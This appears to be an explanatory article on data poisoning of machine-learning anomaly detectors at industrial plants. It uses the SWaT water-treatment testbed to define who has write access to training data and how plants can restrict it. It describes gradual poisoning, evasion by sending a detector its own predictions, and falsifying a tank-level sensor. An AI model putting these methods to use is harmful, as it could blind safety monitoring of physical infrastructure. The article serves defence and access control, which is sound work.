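# Data poisoning of industrial machine-learning pipelines: who can change the training data and how to restrict it

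## How an industrial plant's data reaches a learned model

Factories, waterworks and power stations run machine-learning models on measurements from their own equipment, such as tank levels, temperatures, pressures, flows and whether pumps are on or off. A model learns from past records what ordinary operation looks like, or what tends to come before a breakdown, and engineers then use it to assess new readings. Anyone who can change the records can change what the model learns. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters training inputs so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. Training inputs are any data that shape a model during training, including sensor readings, stored records, the labels people put on them and the rules for selecting which records to use.

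Industrial plants depend on operational technology (OT), the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. OT data starts as measurements of physical quantities, and the plant has often used those measurements to open a valve or stop a pump before they reach a training set.

### The path of one reading

Much of the research on learned detectors for such plants uses data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, a working, scaled-down water treatment plant that produces five gallons a minute. It opened in 2015, according to *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017), where ICS stands for industrial control system. Its six stages take in and store raw water, dose it with chemicals, filter it through fine membranes, destroy the remaining chlorine with ultraviolet lamps, purify the water by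 reverse osmosis, and store the product.

*A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes eleven days of continuous operation in December 2015. The plant ran normally for the first seven days. The team launched 36 attacks over the next four, though the *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page of iTrust, the centre that runs the testbed, gives the number as 41. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) still lists the dataset as a standard benchmark.

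In the first stage, a tank holds raw water, and an ultrasonic transmitter tagged LIT101 measures the water level. *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) gives its operating range as 500 to 1,100 mm. The transmitter sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. *HyPLC* (2019), a paper on verifying PLC programs, gives a simplified version of the logic for this tank. The PLC closes the inlet valve before the level passes an upper trigger and keeps the outflow pump off while the level is below a lower one. This logic does not use the inflow rate, so it cannot check the level against it, and a false level reading moves the valve just as a true one would.

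The reading travels from the PLC to the supervisory computers, called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), and to the screens where operators watch the plant. It also goes to the historian, the database that stores a plant's sensor readings and equipment states over time. SWaT's historian writes one record a second with 51 attributes, 25 from sensors and 26 from actuators such as pumps and valves, and it stored 946,722 records over the eleven days. The historian takes no measurements of its own, so if the PLC received a false level, the historian stores that false level.

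Sensors report at different rates, and the log repeats a sensor's last value until a new one arrives, as Wang and colleagues explain. In their sample, the pH reading stays at 8.19008 for seven consecutive rows. Anyone checking the log later therefore can't treat a repeated value as proof of a fault or an attack. The same sample shows LIT101 at about 261 mm, far below its operating range, presumably because the team began recording with every tank empty and the first tank took about five hours to fill. Those hours are included in the seven "normal" days, so a model trained on all seven days learns to treat start-up as normal operation, even without an attack.

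Next, someone exports the data. Goh and colleagues exported the history of each sensor and actuator to its own file, dropped three status columns (questionable, annotated and substituted) as redundant, and merged the rest into one table. They had launched the attacks themselves and logged the start and end times, so they labelled the rows by hand, marking every row between those times as an attack. At a real plant, they write, faults or attacks "can only be assumed at best".

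Working pipelines are usually messier. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data*, list historian exports, archived sensor traces, engineering workstations, alarm logs, operators' annotations and automated preprocessing as possible inputs to a single training set. In their work on SWaT, they removed the timestamps, discarded seven columns that never changed, and rescaled the remaining 44 to a common range. They then fitted their detectors only on rows labelled "normal". Researchers often train this way because normal operation is much easier to collect than a good range of attacks. The detector never learns from the label itself, which is used only to select rows for training.

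What comes out of training here is an anomaly detector, a model of normal operation that raises an alert when readings depart from it. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, use an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes a stretch of readings into a compact form and reconstructs them from it. Training adjusts the network until the squared difference between reconstruction and record is as small as possible. Once the detector is running, it computes at each time step $t$ the largest gap between any reconstructed value and the value the plant reported,

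$$r_t = \max_i |\hat{y}_{t,i} - y_{t,i}|,$$

where $i$ runs over the sensors and actuators. It raises an alert only if $r_t$ exceeds a detection threshold $\tau$ at every step of a short window, which spares the operators an alarm for each brief spike. Such a detector usually sits on the same part of the network as the SCADA computers. Unlike the PLC's logic it covers all the variables together, so a level that stays flat while water pours in can stand out even though 700 mm is a perfectly good level for the tank.

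### What the models do, and why plants retrain them

Models of industrial plants are learned from data partly because writing them by hand can be too difficult, even though engineers designed the plants. Wang and colleagues report that experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board tried to write a model even for SWaT, a small plant, and failed after months of effort because the system was too complicated.

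Industrial plants use machine learning for more than anomaly detection. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, groups the uses by where in the plant they occur. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or balance loads. At the SCADA level, quality-control models search process data for early signs of equipment problems. At the historian level, predictive maintenance models estimate when a machine will need repair; the guidance describes a hypothetical model meant to give thirty days' warning of a generator failure. Large language models mostly run in the business network and may use data exported from the plant. Forecasting is also common. Kravchik and colleagues cite a model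 that predicts the mass flow in an industrial boiler and is retrained because the way fuel enters the boiler is not standardised.

The boiler is an example of drift, which is gradual, legitimate change in a process or sensor. Equipment ages, sensors lose calibration, the seasons change the raw water, or somebody puts a spare pump into service. A detector trained on last year's normal operation then raises alarms about this year's. Drift is visible in SWaT within eleven days. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) compared each variable's distribution between the normal week and the attack days and found that many differed greatly, although LIT101's hardly changed. Attacks account for some of the differences, but *DAICS* (2020) finds that the normal behaviour of some devices changed as well. Over longer periods the effect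 can be severe. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work on two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, where drift had made a detector trained on the older data useless.

*CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) measured how much updating improves a detector on SWaT. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. The detector scored 0.291 without any update and 0.752 after adapting to the new data. The second figure depends on the threshold (a looser setting gave 0.624), and a measure that ignores the threshold rose only from 0.827 to 0.889. Much of the loss without updating therefore seems to come from normal readings drifting past a threshold that engineers set on old data. This still matters, because an operator who gets false alarms all day has little use for the detector, and CISA accordingly advises plants to keep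 refining their models with new OT data.

Retraining is ordinary maintenance, and each round brings new data into the model. How much it brings in depends on the rule that selects the data. Kravchik and colleagues assume a cautious rule, under which only readings that raised no alert go back into training. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) uses nearly the opposite rule. A drift detector picks out the readings that deviate from the old training data, and the plant periodically retrains its intrusion detector on them. Kim and colleagues also select from the readings that raised alarms. They keep the ones that resemble earlier hard but normal cases and learn from them without labels, on a stream that contains both SWaT's attacks and its normal operation. Unfamiliar readings are the most useful for fixing drift, because a model learns little from readings it already handles well, but an attacker's readings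 are also unfamiliar, so a rule that looks for such readings can also select the attacker's.

### Poisoning, evasion, faults and theft

One of the SWaT attacks shows why a false level reading can do harm twice. To make the first tank overflow, the research team shut off the outflow pump and held LIT101's reading at 700 mm for twelve minutes. That value is well inside the operating range, so the condition for closing the inlet valve was never met, whatever the actual water level. This first harm, which required no machine learning, appeared at once, and the readings took nearly two hours to settle.

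The second harm would come later, when the plant retrains the model. The historian now holds twelve minutes of false levels, about 720 records. The published dataset labels them "attack", so anyone training on normal data leaves them out. A plant with no attack log could include them as normal operation, and the model would then have an example in which a flat level beside a stopped pump is normal. One episode might well have no effect on the model, since 720 records are less than 0.2 per cent of the roughly 495,000 in SWaT's normal week. An attacker who means to poison the model would repeat the false readings and would probably shift them in small steps so that each passes as normal, a method called gradual poisoning.

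In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the data that a trained model receives, rather than its training data, and has to keep changing it for as long as there is something to hide. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, did this to a detector trained on SWaT. In one version, the attacker computes the detector's prediction for a sensor's next second and sends it in place of the real reading, so the difference between the two values the detector compares is zero. To hide the physical attacks, they had to falsify data from an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors, or 3.74 of 26 when the detector also monitored the states of pumps and valves.

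Those numbers are small, and they seem at odds with the view of Kravchik and colleagues that evasion may be very hard for someone who controls only some of the sensors. But the attackers in the two papers have different access. Zizzo's attacker can send false readings to the detector while the PLC continues to receive different ones. Kravchik's attacker falsifies readings at the sensor, so the PLC and the detector get the same false value, and a reading that the detector would accept may no longer cause the PLC to do damage. This second attacker can get around the problem by poisoning the training data so that the detector learns to accept the damaging reading before it is sent.

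A sensor fault can put the same wrong numbers into a training set as an attacker can, and they affect the model in the same way. CISA covers both cases with the phrase "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". Reserving "poisoning" for deliberate changes is still useful because the defences differ. Plants install redundant sensors on the assumption that two will seldom fail in the same way at the same time. An attacker can falsify both together, and Kravchik and colleagues note that redundant sensors tend to share a location, a level of protection and a supplier. Clerical accidents belong with the faults. Ozbek and colleagues list missing labels, misaligned event times and careless merging of exports as ways attack records can accidentally enter a "normal" archive.

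Stealing data does not alter the model. A thief who copies the historian, or queries a deployed model to infer what it trained on, only learns something about the plant. Poisoning requires write access, meaning some ability to change what a model trains on, whether through an account, a cable or the surroundings of a sensor. Stolen data can help a poisoner, though. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that reading the training data or the model may be crucial for stronger attacks, and the attacker in Kravchik's work knows both the sensors' past values and the detector's parameters.

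Poisoning attacks also differ in their aims. NIST separates availability attacks, which degrade a model on nearly everything until it is useless, from targeted attacks, which change its output on a few chosen cases. At the tank, an availability attack would make the detector miss most real trouble, or raise so many false alarms that operators switch it off. A targeted attack would leave it working, except that it would no longer react when the level reads low while the tank is full. NIST classes the poisoning of retrained industrial detectors as an availability attack, which fits badly with its own description of the aim as keeping real attacks undetected. In Kravchik's formulation, the attack succeeds only if the chosen event and normal readings both stay below the threshold $\tau$. Standard performance measures usually reveal a model that has got worse at everything, but a model with one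 blind spot can pass the same tests unless somebody tests for that event.

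## What counts as write access to training inputs

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, distinguish two permissions an attacker may have. With "write" permission, the attacker can change the training data directly. With only "append" permission, the attacker can send new data for the model to learn from but cannot change stored data. They had web traffic in mind, where a server's owner can lock the stored data but cannot easily stop strangers from sending requests, and a detector that keeps learning from traffic learns from those requests too.

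Industrial plants have the same division, but both permissions change what the model learns, so it is awkward to call only one of them "write". "Edit access" is a clearer name for the power to change stored data. "Write access" then covers any ability to change what the model learns, including editing and appending.

### Appending and editing

Someone with edit access can immediately rewrite last year's records, while someone with only append access can affect records only from now on and has to wait for the next retraining.

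The difference shrinks when the model learns from a rolling window of recent data. Kloft and Laskov's detector keeps $n$ points, treats their mean $\mathbf{c}$ as normal, and raises an alert for anything more than a fixed distance from it. When a new point $\mathbf{x}$ arrives, an old point $\mathbf{x}_i$ drops out and the mean moves to

$$\mathbf{c}' = \mathbf{c} + \frac{1}{n}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_i).$$

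If a training set holds $n$ points and each new point replaces the oldest, an attacker who supplies every new point for $n$ steps controls the whole set without editing any existing data. The historian may still hold all the honest readings, but the model no longer learns from them.

Append access at a sensor is also worse in one way than append access to a web server, because false readings replace true ones, while an attacker's requests to a server arrive alongside everyone else's. SWaT's historian stores one value per second for the level in the first tank, so if an attacker falsifies the level at the transmitter, the true level is never recorded. It then can't be restored from a backup, as it might be if the attacker had edited the database instead.

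### The definition and its eight kinds

A person has write access to a model's training inputs if they can change the data the model learns from, regardless of their passwords, job title or intentions. Formally, let $D(a)$ be the data, including labels, that reach training after the person takes action $a$. The person has write access if they can take either of two actions, $a$ and $a'$, for which $D(a) \neq D(a')$.

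Write access is often read more narrowly. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) treats the ability to "write into the dataset used for training the model" as a precondition of poisoning. If that means a file permission, it leaves out everyone who can reach a sensor. The same omission affects a survey of 271 people working with AI, reported by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Of the respondents, 71.6 per cent said that third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6 per cent said that the data were public. Grosse and colleagues note that these answers concern the final training set, and that someone may still tamper with data at a public source. Only 47.1 per cent of those with inaccessible data used no public sources. A plant manager could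 likewise answer "not accessible" in good faith even if outsiders could reach a level transmitter in an unlocked yard.

Under the broad definition, a yes-or-no test would count everyone in town as having write access, because opening a tap changes the flow at the waterworks. It helps to also ask how precisely a person can choose the values, for which sensors, and for how long. The kinds of access in the table differ greatly on all three. The table's last column gives the nearest heading in NIST's taxonomy.

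| What the person can do | Pipeline stage | Account on the plant's computers? | NIST heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence the quantity being measured | Physical process, before the sensor | No | Training data control |
| Falsify a sensor's signal | Sensor or transmitter | Usually not, though reprogramming may require one | Training data control |
| Alter data in transit | Links between sensor, PLC and historian | Not on an unprotected cable; often on the plant network | Training data control |
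| Append records | Historian, or imports into it | Yes, unless a device appends them automatically | Training data control |
| Edit stored records | Historian, archives, exported files | Yes | Training data control |
| Set labels | Annotation, after storage | Usually, unless the label is itself a reading | Training data control, without a "label limit" |
| Choose which data enter retraining | Selection, before training | Yes | None of its own |
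| Change the training code | Training | Yes, or control of a library that the plant installs | Source code control |

Write access includes access through a stolen account and the ability to tamper with a sensor. Kravchik and colleagues observe that an attacker can replace a sensor, reprogram it, influence it from outside or send false data down its cable, all without entering the protected network behind the PLC.

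Someone who can influence the measured quantity can change the training data without falsifying any records. Suppose someone runs a pump against a half-closed valve every night for a month. The sensors report the pressure and flow correctly, so a check for false readings would find nothing, and a detector retrained on that month's data learns to treat this as normal operation.

Blocking data in transit counts as altering them. If a log fills gaps with the last value, as SWaT's does, someone could add a run of identical values to the history just by interrupting the connection.

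Edits to stored records can leave a trace, but it survives only if the people preparing the data keep it. The SWaT team dropped several status columns as redundant, including one named "substituted", which presumably marks values that somebody had replaced. Nothing suggests tampering in that case, but dropping such a column from another plant's data could remove the evidence of an edit.

Some labels, such as failure dates and attack times, are set by whoever annotates the records. In regression, where a model predicts a number, the label may be another measurement. For example, in a model that predicts the mass flow in a boiler, the label is the recorded flow, so a person who can falsify the flow meter's readings can set labels without using an annotation tool. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) distinguishes between attackers who can change only the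 labels, only the other inputs, or both.

The definition covers only some changes to training code. Making a script skip certain rows changes the data the model learns from. Changing the random number generator, one of NIST's examples, alters the resulting model without changing the data. Anyone who can edit the script can do either, and can also rewrite readings or labels as the script loads them, so it makes sense to treat permission to edit the script as write access.

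### How NIST divides the attacker's capabilities

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current edition of the NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, lists six attacker capabilities for predictive models. Training data control means "inserting or modifying training samples". Model control means changing the model's parameters, and testing data control means changing what the finished model receives. Source code control includes third-party libraries, which are often open source. Query access lets an attacker submit inputs and see the outputs. The remaining entry, label limit, is a restriction under which the attacker can choose the training samples but not their labels.

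Query access, model control and testing data control are not write access to training inputs, although model control may do just as much damage. The label limit fits industrial plants fairly well. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate it with malware. Anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, but the file is labeled using antivirus signatures or another external method. Similarly, someone who falsifies a sensor chooses the reading, but the plant decides whether the record counts as normal operation, often based only on the absence of an alert.

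"Inserting or modifying" combines Kloft and Laskov's two permissions into one category, which also covers the first five rows of the table, from touching a thermometer to logging in as an administrator. This is reasonable for a general taxonomy, but a plant that uses only this category cannot tell whether a stronger password or a fence would help.

An earlier NIST draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), divided poisoning more finely. It defined indirect poisoning as the corruption of data before pre-processing by an attacker without access to the pre-processed data. It divided direct poisoning into injecting new data, manipulating existing inputs or labels, and corrupting the learning algorithm. It also identified the physical domain of input sensors as a target. NIST withdrew the draft in 2023, when the present series replaced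 it. The old division is arguably more useful for a factory because it takes into account where in the pipeline the change happens.

The current taxonomy also treats control of training data and control of testing data as separate capabilities, and identifies backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in a model, as the only attacks in the literature that require both. An intruder who controls a sensor has both, because the running detector checks each reading and the historian stores it for the next retraining. An intruder who can only edit the historian controls the training data but not the testing data, and would still need a way to send the false level on the day of the attack.

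### Some whole records, or one sensor in every record

A training set from a plant is a table, with a row for each moment and a column for each sensor or actuator. Someone who can edit part of an archive controls some rows completely, while someone who has taken over a level transmitter controls one cell in every new row.

Much of the theory of poisoning deals with attackers who alter whole records, the rows of the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who controls a single sensor can partly alter every record, in training and in use, which is a poisoning rate of 100 per cent. Defences with a proven guarantee against whole-record tampering typically assume a small rate, often below 1 per cent, so their guarantees do not cover this attacker. Hammoudeh and Lowd's own defence divides the columns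 among several small models, so that one bad sensor can mislead only one of them.

Statisticians ran into the same problem with ordinary errors. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, contrast bad cases, where a whole row is suspect, with bad cells scattered through the table. If each cell goes wrong independently with probability $\varepsilon$ and there are $d$ columns, the chance that a row contains at least one bad cell is

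$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^d.$$

If 5 per cent of cells are bad, independently of one another, 51 per cent of rows in a 14-column dataset contain at least one bad cell. With SWaT's 51 columns, the share is about 93 per cent. Robust methods that work by rows need at least half of the rows to be entirely clean, so they fail long before most cells are bad.

A more extreme case is one sensor whose readings are all false. This affects fewer than 2 per cent of SWaT's cells but leaves no clean row. Methods designed for bad cells do not necessarily help either. A leading one that Hubert and colleagues describe must treat at least half of the cells in every column as reliable, and in this column every cell is false. In practice, an attacker who starts today is adding to years of genuine readings, so the false share of the column depends on how much history the plant trains on.

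This helps settle a disagreement about how much data an attacker can plausibly alter. Grosse and colleagues think researchers assume too much. In the survey of the field they rely on, 13 of 16 poisoning papers altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, a range that hardly matched what their respondents reported. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* argues that large fractions are realistic because training data often come from sensors or OT equipment that an attacker can compromise. Both can be right, because an attacker who would struggle to alter 10 per cent of complete records may need only physical access to a sensor to change one value in every record.

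Control of a single column has its own limits. Someone who can edit whole records can make all 51 values consistent, for example with the pump off, the flow at zero and the level constant. Someone who controls only one transmitter can falsify the level but not the flow readings, and a detector that compares them may flag the mismatch. The false level does affect other recorded values a little, because the PLC acts on it. If the transmitter reports a low tank level, the inlet valve stays open, and the historian correctly records an open valve.

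### Hard cases

Poisoning needs more than access: the change must also be deliberate and aimed at the model.

Someone who warms a temperature sensor by hand has write access, even without an account or tools. The sensor correctly reports its own temperature, but the reading is wrong for the room. This is poisoning if the person wants a model to learn from the reading, but not if they only want the heating to switch off.

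Something close to this may have happened at a Paris airport in April 2026, when a temperature reading jumped and no longer matched another sensor in the city. People had bet on the day's temperature through Polymarket, an online prediction market. According to Michigan Public (2026), local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, and people online suggested a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The French weather service complained to the airport police. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) describes the alleged offence as tampering with the operation of an automated data processing system, which could also describe hacking. Investigators had not established the cause when these reports appeared. If a trader did it, the purpose was presumably to win a bet. A forecasting model trained on that station's data would still have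 learned from the false reading, even though nobody had deliberately poisoned the model.

In an older American case with a confirmed motive, two Colorado farmers took part in a scheme in 2016 and 2017 to tamper with rain gauges, making rainfall appear lower so that federal crop insurance would pay out. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that they had agreed to pay over $6.5 million. Any harm to a model trained on the gauge data would have been a side effect.

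A supplier that delivers damper fuel to a boiler changes the readings, and retraining carries the change into the model. This gives the supplier coarse write access, since it cannot choose individual values and probably doesn't know when retraining happens. Ordinary variation in the fuel is drift, but it would be poisoning if the supplier lowered the quality in small steps to get the customer's quality-control model to accept bad batches as normal.

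A customer with a smart meter has append access to the utility's training data because the meter sends in the household's consumption automatically. Running the washing machine at night changes that data but doesn't poison it. Tampering with the meter to get a smaller bill is fraud. It is also poisoning if the customer lowers the readings gradually so that a theft detector learns to classify low consumption as normal for that house. The table's layout determines whether the customer controls the readings in a few rows (one row per household per day) or an entire column (one column per household).

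An operator who closes alerts may have write access to the training data, depending on the retraining rule. If the plant excludes all data that raised an alert, as Kravchik and colleagues assume, closing an alert doesn't affect training. If the plant recovers false alarms to keep up with drift, closing an alert as false labels the data and selects it for training, even though the operator hasn't changed any values. This is poisoning if the operator knows the alert was real and wants the detector to stop raising it, but a mistake if the operator is tired and misjudges the alert. Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who send junk data to cause false alarms. Such an attacker could wear an operator down until the operator closes real alerts as false too. If the attacker's aim is to corrupt the retrained model, the attacker is poisoning it through the operator's account.

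A contractor who miscalibrates a transmitter has write access, and may put the same error into that sensor's column in every record until somebody notices. This is not poisoning, because the contractor did not mean to do it. NIST publications by Tabassi and colleagues and by Vassilev and colleagues also put unintentional flaws outside the study of attacks. An engineer can find out in advance who is able to recalibrate a transmitter, but can seldom tell from the readings why somebody did it. If the contractor later learned that the error had blinded the detector and left it in place for that reason, the mistake would arguably become poisoning, even though the readings would not change.

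## Who can change the data in a plant, and who needs to

A contractor who recalibrates a transmitter needs write access because the job is to change the sensor's readings. Other people have write access only because someone once gave them an account that was convenient, and the plant can withdraw that access without stopping anyone's work. To find unneeded access, the plant has to compare what each job requires (reading data, appending records, editing old ones, labelling, or approving other people's changes) with what the people and programs doing that job are able to do.

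The data access each job needs follows fairly directly from the work. It is harder to establish what access each job gets by default, because surveys of OT security mostly count incidents and remote connections rather than permissions by job, and practices vary between plants.

### Technicians, engineers, operators and administrators

Instrument technicians install, repair and calibrate sensors. To test a pressure transmitter, a technician usually closes it off from the pipe and applies a known pressure, which the historian then records as if it were the pressure in the pipe. The technician should be able to label those readings as a test, since nobody else may know about it. Reading the historian helps the technician check the result, but the job doesn't require editing the recorded data. However, technicians often use a shared login on the engineering workstation, the computer staff use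 to program the PLCs, and that login may also let them edit the historian.

Control engineers write the PLC programs, which convert, for example, a transmitter's electrical signal into a level in millimetres. Changing the conversion factor alters every later record of that level. Engineers need to be able to change new data in this way to do their job, and they are also a natural choice to approve conversions that contractors propose. They don't need to change past readings, though administrator rights on their workstations may let them.

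Operators change the measured quantities all day by starting pumps and opening valves. Many also append records by typing in results that no sensor supplies, such as a laboratory chlorine test, and they may set labels when they close alerts. CISA considers operators' expertise necessary for good training data, partly because safety-related edge cases are hard to capture. A plant that took operators out of labelling would therefore probably get a worse model. Operators don't need to reprogram transmitters or PLCs, but they can if the control room uses the engineers' login.

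Historian administrators have the best reason to hold edit access, because they import missing readings, remove duplicates and correct wrong timestamps after an outage. They also decide how the historian compresses data. Many historians skip a reading that barely differs from the last stored one, so a coarser setting removes small movements from all later training data without anyone editing a record. Administrators do not need to label which periods count as normal operation, but full rights over the database usually let them change those labels too.

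### Equipment makers and system integrators

Few plants rely entirely on their own staff. Equipment makers update and repair the PLCs, pumps and analysers they sold, often remotely. System integrators, the firms that connect equipment from several makers into one working plant, may have written most of the PLC code. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation, surveyed 696 practitioners (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). If their main automation vendor disappeared, 58 per cent of respondents said their operations would be down within a year, and only 10 per cent said they could operate indefinitely. Most plants therefore cannot realistically cut vendors off to protect a training set.

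The access these firms need changes over time. An equipment maker needs to read diagnostics and occasionally change the program in its own equipment during an agreed session. An integrator needs almost every kind of access to the control system while commissioning a plant and almost none afterwards, but an account created for commissioning can easily remain after the work ends.

*Survey Identifies Gaps in Securing OT Access* reports that 73 per cent of organisations surveyed let third parties into their OT, with an average of 77 third parties per organisation, and that 35 per cent named excessive privileges as a problem. SANS points out that a virtual private network with multifactor login confirms who is connecting but does not determine which devices that person may reach or what they may do there.

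*State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, a SANS survey of 330 professionals (Christopher, 2025), found that 31 per cent had no formal central inventory of their active remote access points, or no inventory at all. At most 13 per cent had fully introduced real-time approval of remote sessions, or recording that staff can replay. Restrictions on vendor access were more common, especially at sites with mandatory security rules. Sixty per cent mentioned a lack of time, money or staff, the most frequent obstacle to doing more.

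SANS notes that integrators often have trusted access to many industrial sites, along with detailed documentation of them. One integrator's account could therefore give write access to the training data of several plants. An integrator could also corrupt data at several plants by mistake, if it copies the same faulty conversion factor from one customer's PLC to the next.

Some people have unintended access to the plant's network. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an analysis by the security company Forescout, which found that OT devices often share a network segment with other business equipment. An office contractor on such a segment may be able to reach a PLC or historian. Whether the contractor can also write to the device depends on whether it requires a password and who knows it.

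Vendors increasingly supply the model as well as the equipment. CISA reports that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. It tells plants to find out how vendors use their data, particularly from the cloud or from abroad. If the vendor trains the model, its staff choose the records and the training code, and the plant may have only append access to the training data, through its own sensors. If the vendor pools data from several customers, those customers also have append access to the model's training data.

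### The people and programs that prepare the data

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies, uses the term "data consumers" for technical staff who build or run AI systems on data they did not produce or annotate. This describes most data engineers and model developers who work for a plant. They can change thousands of records with one command, but they may never have seen the tank that a record describes, so they would find it hard to notice a false level reading.

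Labelling staff need to read sensor histories, alarm logs and maintenance records, and to write labels. They don't need to change readings. They often need a domain expert's help to label well. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 37.8 per cent of respondents worked with a domain expert, and another 4 per cent wanted one but had not found one. In a plant, the expert is likely to be an operator or engineer who already has write access further up the pipeline.

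Data engineers export, merge and rescale the records. They usually get edit access for this work, but they can do nearly all of it by reading one table and writing the results to another, as the NSA guidance recommends. Anyone who makes a lasting change should leave the original in place, store the result as a new entry, and document and sign the change. Append access is then enough for everything except deleting old material.

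Model developers need to read the prepared data, choose which of it to use, and change the training code. Leaving SWaT's five start-up hours out of a training set, for example, is a sensible choice that a control engineer could usefully approve. Developers don't need to alter readings or labels, but in a shared project folder they often can. Outsiders can also affect training through the code developers use. Of Grosse and colleagues' respondents, 88.8 per cent used open-source code to develop their models. The paper cites attacks in which an altered library changes the order in which a model receives its training data, but notes that the attacker must first get the library onto the victim's machine.

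Cloud administrators create accounts, allocate storage and arrange backups. They don't need to read or change the data, but they can usually grant themselves permission to do both. Christopher found that only 17 per cent of respondents used no cloud services in their OT or business networks. This suggests that most plants have cloud administrators, though it doesn't show how many keep training data in the cloud.

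Service accounts are logins that programs use. A collector appends readings to the historian, an export program reads the historian and appends a copy elsewhere, and a training program reads the copy and writes a model. None of them needs to edit a stored reading. People tend to give these accounts broad rights anyway, because a program fails if it lacks a permission, and excess permissions cause no errors that would lead anyone to review them.

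### A count for one water plant

The following table is an illustration. The plant is invented, and so are its permissions, though none of them is exotic.

The plant retrains one anomaly detector each month on historian data that a program copies to a cloud project. Technicians, control engineers and operators share a login on the engineering workstation, and the equipment maker and the integrator use the same login remotely. Anyone using it can run equipment, reconfigure transmitters, reprogram PLCs, and add or change readings in the historian. Technicians and operators enter labels through a separate form, and the historian administrator can change those entries. Everyone in the cloud project has full rights over its files. This month the equipment maker has one PLC to update and the integrator has no work.

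The columns are the eight kinds of write access defined earlier. "Transit" includes changes made inside the PLC. "Excess" means the role has access it doesn't need, and a dash means it neither has nor needs that access.

| Role | Process | Sensor | Transit | Append | Edit | Label | Choose | Code | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument technician | need | need | need | excess | excess | need | – | – | 2 |
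| Control engineer | need | excess | need | excess | excess | – | – | – | 3 |
| Operator | need | excess | excess | need | excess | need | – | – | 3 |
| Historian administrator | – | – | need | need | need | excess | – | – | 1 |
| Equipment maker | excess | excess | need | excess | excess | – | – | – | 4 |
| System integrator | excess | excess | excess | excess | excess | – | – | – | 5 |
| Labelling staff | – | – | – | excess | excess | need | excess | excess | 4 |
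| Data engineer | – | – | – | need | excess | excess | need | excess | 3 |
| Model developer | – | – | – | excess | excess | excess | need | need | 3 |
| Cloud administrator | – | – | – | excess | excess | excess | excess | excess | 5 |
| Export service account | – | – | – | need | excess | excess | excess | excess | 4 |
| **Excess** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 | **37** |

The eleven roles hold 56 of 88 possible permissions but need only 19, so about two-thirds of the access in this plant is excess. The gap is widest for editing, where every role can change at least some stored records but only the historian administrator needs to.

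Of the 37 excess permissions, 17 come from the shared engineering login and 14 from the full rights in the cloud project. Separate, narrower accounts would remove many of these. The other six belong to the two administrators and are harder to remove, because an administrator who loses a right can often restore it.

The total depends on the assumptions, and some permissions are more dangerous than others. An operator who runs a pump oddly changes a few columns for one night, while a cloud administrator can rewrite the whole training set. Even a perfect clean-up leaves 19 permissions in place. For example, the technician can still change what a level transmitter reports, because the job requires it.

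In a small waterworks, one person may be the technician, the control engineer and the historian administrator. That person needs six of the eight kinds of access, everything except choosing the data and changing the code, so dividing permissions by job achieves little. This dependence on a few people seems common. Zorz reports that 68 per cent of the SANS respondents expected the loss of one or two veteran employees to delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk.

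### What practitioners report

The survey by Grosse and colleagues is the best-known attempt to find out how much access outsiders have to training data in practice. The anonymous 43-question questionnaire ran from April to July 2023. The team recruited people who worked directly with AI, mainly through LinkedIn and online practitioner groups, and did not pay them. Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question. About half had models in production, and about three-quarters worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America.

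Only about 18 people said that third parties could access their training data. To estimate how much data an outsider might alter, the team asked what share came from public sources such as the internet. Of the respondents, 30.3 per cent used no public data, 20.4 per cent used some but less than 10 per cent, and up to 30.3 per cent may have taken more than 30 per cent of their data from public sources. At most 10.7 per cent fell between 10 and 30 per cent, the range that most poisoning papers assume, so the team called for more work on attacks that alter less than 10 per cent of the data.

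That advice is sound, but the evidence for the gap in the middle is weaker than it looks. The printed questionnaire has no option between "10%-15%" and "25%-50%", so participants could not choose half of the range that turned out to be rare. A fifth of the participants did not answer the question.

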